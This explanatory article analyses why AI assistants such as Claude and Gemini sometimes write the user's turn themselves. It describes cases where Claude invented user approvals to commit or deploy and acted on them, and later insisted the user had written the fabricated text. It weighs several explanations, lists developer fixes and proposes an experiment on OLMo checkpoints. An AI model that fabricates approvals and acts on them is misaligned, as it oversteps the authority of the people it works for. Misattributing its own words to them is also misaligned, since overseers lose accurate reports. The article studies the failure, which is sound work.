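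Most of these outputs were documents, not user messages. Twice, though, the model wrote a user's message partway through its output and then answered it. In one case, the invented user described learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother and broke off mid-sentence. The model then noted that "the user's message" had been cut off, guessed how it would have ended and gave advice about the dough.

*What Claude Saw Below*, an essay from August 2026, describes several hundred more samples, many of them from an account where Claude had saved memories of the user. In some, Claude wrote as that user and included real details of their life. If the user asked about one of these afterwards, the model insisted that the user had written it. The writer could no longer trigger the failure reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and suspected a fix, but knew of no public comment from Anthropic. In *Opus 5 Glitch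 Text*, a discussion of the same failure, one person reproduced it about 70% of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website, then succeeded through the API.

### What developers have fixed

Cursor's staff gave the clearest explanation, confirming two separate faults. Cursor itself sometimes added a message saying that the previous response had been interrupted and asking the model to continue, even when the response was complete. The model also repeated the tags that Cursor puts around users' messages, which could look like a real message. In their last reply, the staff said the first fault had become much less common but they were still tracking the second.

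Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code show that the software sometimes mislabelled messages too. One release fixed a bug that made it treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if the user had typed them. Such messages can no longer approve a pending action. Since July 2026, the notices that background tasks send when they finish have also stated that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals".

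*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a commentary on 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July, lists related changes. For instance, an approval that one session passes to another no longer counts as the user's. These changes limit the damage an invented approval can do, but they don't show why the model writes one.

### Comparing the explanations

The Claude Code cases require two errors. First, the model writes something the user might have said. Then the model or the software treats that text as the user's. An explanation may account for only one of these errors.

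| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Loss on user turns in some training stage | Fluent user messages that resemble the users in that stage's data |
| Chat transcripts in pretraining or midtraining, where every token carries loss | Both sides of a conversation, often with plain labels such as "Human:", and the same ability in the base model |
| A missing or untrained end-of-turn token | Frequent overruns straight after a finished reply |
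| Software that labels messages wrongly | Failures tied to one product, with the wrong label visible in its logs |
| Inference of the speaker from style | Text that sounds like the user treated as the user's, whatever its tag |

A fault with the end-of-turn token fits the Gemini reports best, since the model finished its answer and went straight on to write the user's next message. But this happened only sometimes, and a model that had never learned to produce the token would do it after nearly every reply. The second user's instruction also seemed to help, and an instruction can't fix a wrong stop setting in the software. Gemini had more likely learned to produce the token but occasionally failed to.

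This explanation fits Claude less well. Ten identical calls to Opus 5 gave outputs of between 17 and 4,867 tokens, and all ten ended normally. In the log from March, Claude had already ended its turn with a question. It wrote the approval only after the notice from the background agent caused the software to give it another turn. The monitoring loops also kept giving the model turns when the user had said nothing new. The model wrote an answer, which is the most natural text to follow an unanswered question in a transcript.

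Unmasked user turns would make a model better at writing such an answer. They wouldn't cause an overrun on their own, because the model would still learn to end its own turn first, and the software would stop generation there.

The style of the invented messages is also weak evidence for a missing mask. *What Claude Saw Below* found favourite Claude expressions such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely" in messages attributed to the user. Loss on real people's messages should have made the model sound more like them. Loss on synthetic messages from an earlier Claude could produce this style, but so could ordinary assistant training, which Naous and colleagues found affects what a model writes as a user. However, one person in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* thought the outputs sounded much more human than Claude usually does.

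Another commenter there noticed that many outputs concerned mental illness, flattery or attempts to get around safety rules, and inferred that they came mainly from a safety-related stage of training. The original poster replied that people are more likely to share such outputs than recipes. The commenter had also mostly asked for a "transcript", which could have skewed the topics. Even if the inference is right, it doesn't show that the user turns were included in the loss, because a model also learns from masked turns as context.

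Pretraining almost certainly contributes to the ability to write user messages, since public documents contain many conversations. The "Human:" label in the monitoring loops looks like something from such a document. Because the label is ordinary text, software that ends generation only at special tokens wouldn't stop there. But the invented message in Cursor also had a date, a time zone and Cursor's own "user_query" tags. The model had probably copied this format from earlier in the conversation, and "Human:" may have come from context as well. Pretraining also can't explain why a finished assistant usually stays in its role but occasionally leaves it.

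Dwyer at first blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers then reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and Dwyer added that the explanation was in doubt. The faults that Cursor and Anthropic fixed show that software does mislabel messages. A wrong label could explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had told it to deploy. However, a model must have produced the words "Those are all intentional actually", because mislabelling a message doesn't generate text. Claude Code's software also can't have caused the Opus 5 results, because those tests called the model directly.

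Software could still contribute without an outright error. According to LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to model providers, Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, from 28 May 2026. Before that, a program had to use some other kind of message to tell the model about a finished task. If it used a user message, the model received a user turn that the user hadn't written. The published cases don't show which kind of message Claude Code used.

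Inference from style best explains the second step. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh the role tag, so a model that has just written "please commit" in a user's voice could represent those words as the user's and obey them. The mooncake example fits this explanation closely, because the model wrote a message and answered it within a single reply, where no software could have relabelled it. Claude's later claims that the user wrote the text are weaker evidence, because blaming the user may simply be a plausible reply once the conversation contains an odd message. In the March log, Claude also reversed its position as soon as the user objected.

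The Claude cases seem to require several of these causes at once. The model learned to write user messages in one or more training stages. Something in the conversation, such as an unanswered question or a message that looks unfinished, makes a user's words the likely continuation. The model then treats those words as the user's. Dwyer also mentions a pattern of failures in conversations close to the model's maximum length. The model may track speakers less reliably in long conversations, but long conversations also contain more opportunities for a rare mistake. The Opus 5 failures did not depend on length, since three characters were enough to trigger them.

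### How common the problem is

Nobody outside the companies can tell how often assistants write the user's messages. People post when something goes wrong, and Dwyer suggests they may notice the behaviour only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented message in which the user just says "thanks" would attract little attention.

A very low rate could also produce a steady supply of reports. If an agent invented a user message once in a million turns, there would be 50 new cases a day over 50 million daily turns. (Both numbers are made up.) The rates for Opus 5 come from inputs that people chose because they caused trouble, so they aren't estimates for normal use.

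A version of Claude Code released on 1 July 2026 let the agent continue if the user hadn't answered a question within about 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). In later reports, an agent that goes ahead without an answer may therefore be using this feature rather than obeying an invented message.

The companies haven't published the training data or loss masks for these models, so outsiders can't check the most direct version of the masking explanation.

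### A check on an open model

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing the copies of OLMo from each stage of training, as Nguyen did for the coin-flip bias. They could take four measurements on every copy:

| Measurement | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Open a user turn and see how well the model predicts real users' messages | Good predictions in the base model point to pretraining, and a jump after a later stage points to that stage |
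| Take a finished reply and measure the probability of the end-of-turn token | A low probability points to the token |
| Follow an unanswered question with a notice about a finished task, labelled as a user, tool or system message | More invented answers under the user label point to the software's labelling |
| Put a sentence in a user's style inside an earlier assistant turn and see whether the model obeys it | More obedience than to the same request in the assistant's style points to inference from style |

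A jump after SFT wouldn't prove that the mask was missing, because Shekkizhar and colleagues saw a small model become much better at writing user turns after training with loss only on the assistant's replies. The researchers would therefore need to run the SFT stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with loss on the user turns and once without, and compare the two models on all four measurements. If the unmasked version writes better user messages but invents no more approvals, a missing mask doesn't explain the invented approvals.

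They should also inspect the masks token by token. One researcher suspects that the most recent OLMo models were trained with user turns unmasked at some stage, which can be checked because OLMo's data and code are public.

Sampling may miss a rare failure. If a model invents a user message once in 10,000 turns, researchers would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to "Human:" or "Yes, please" at the start of its own turn would take less compute, and it can reveal differences between training stages even when neither phrase appears in a sample.
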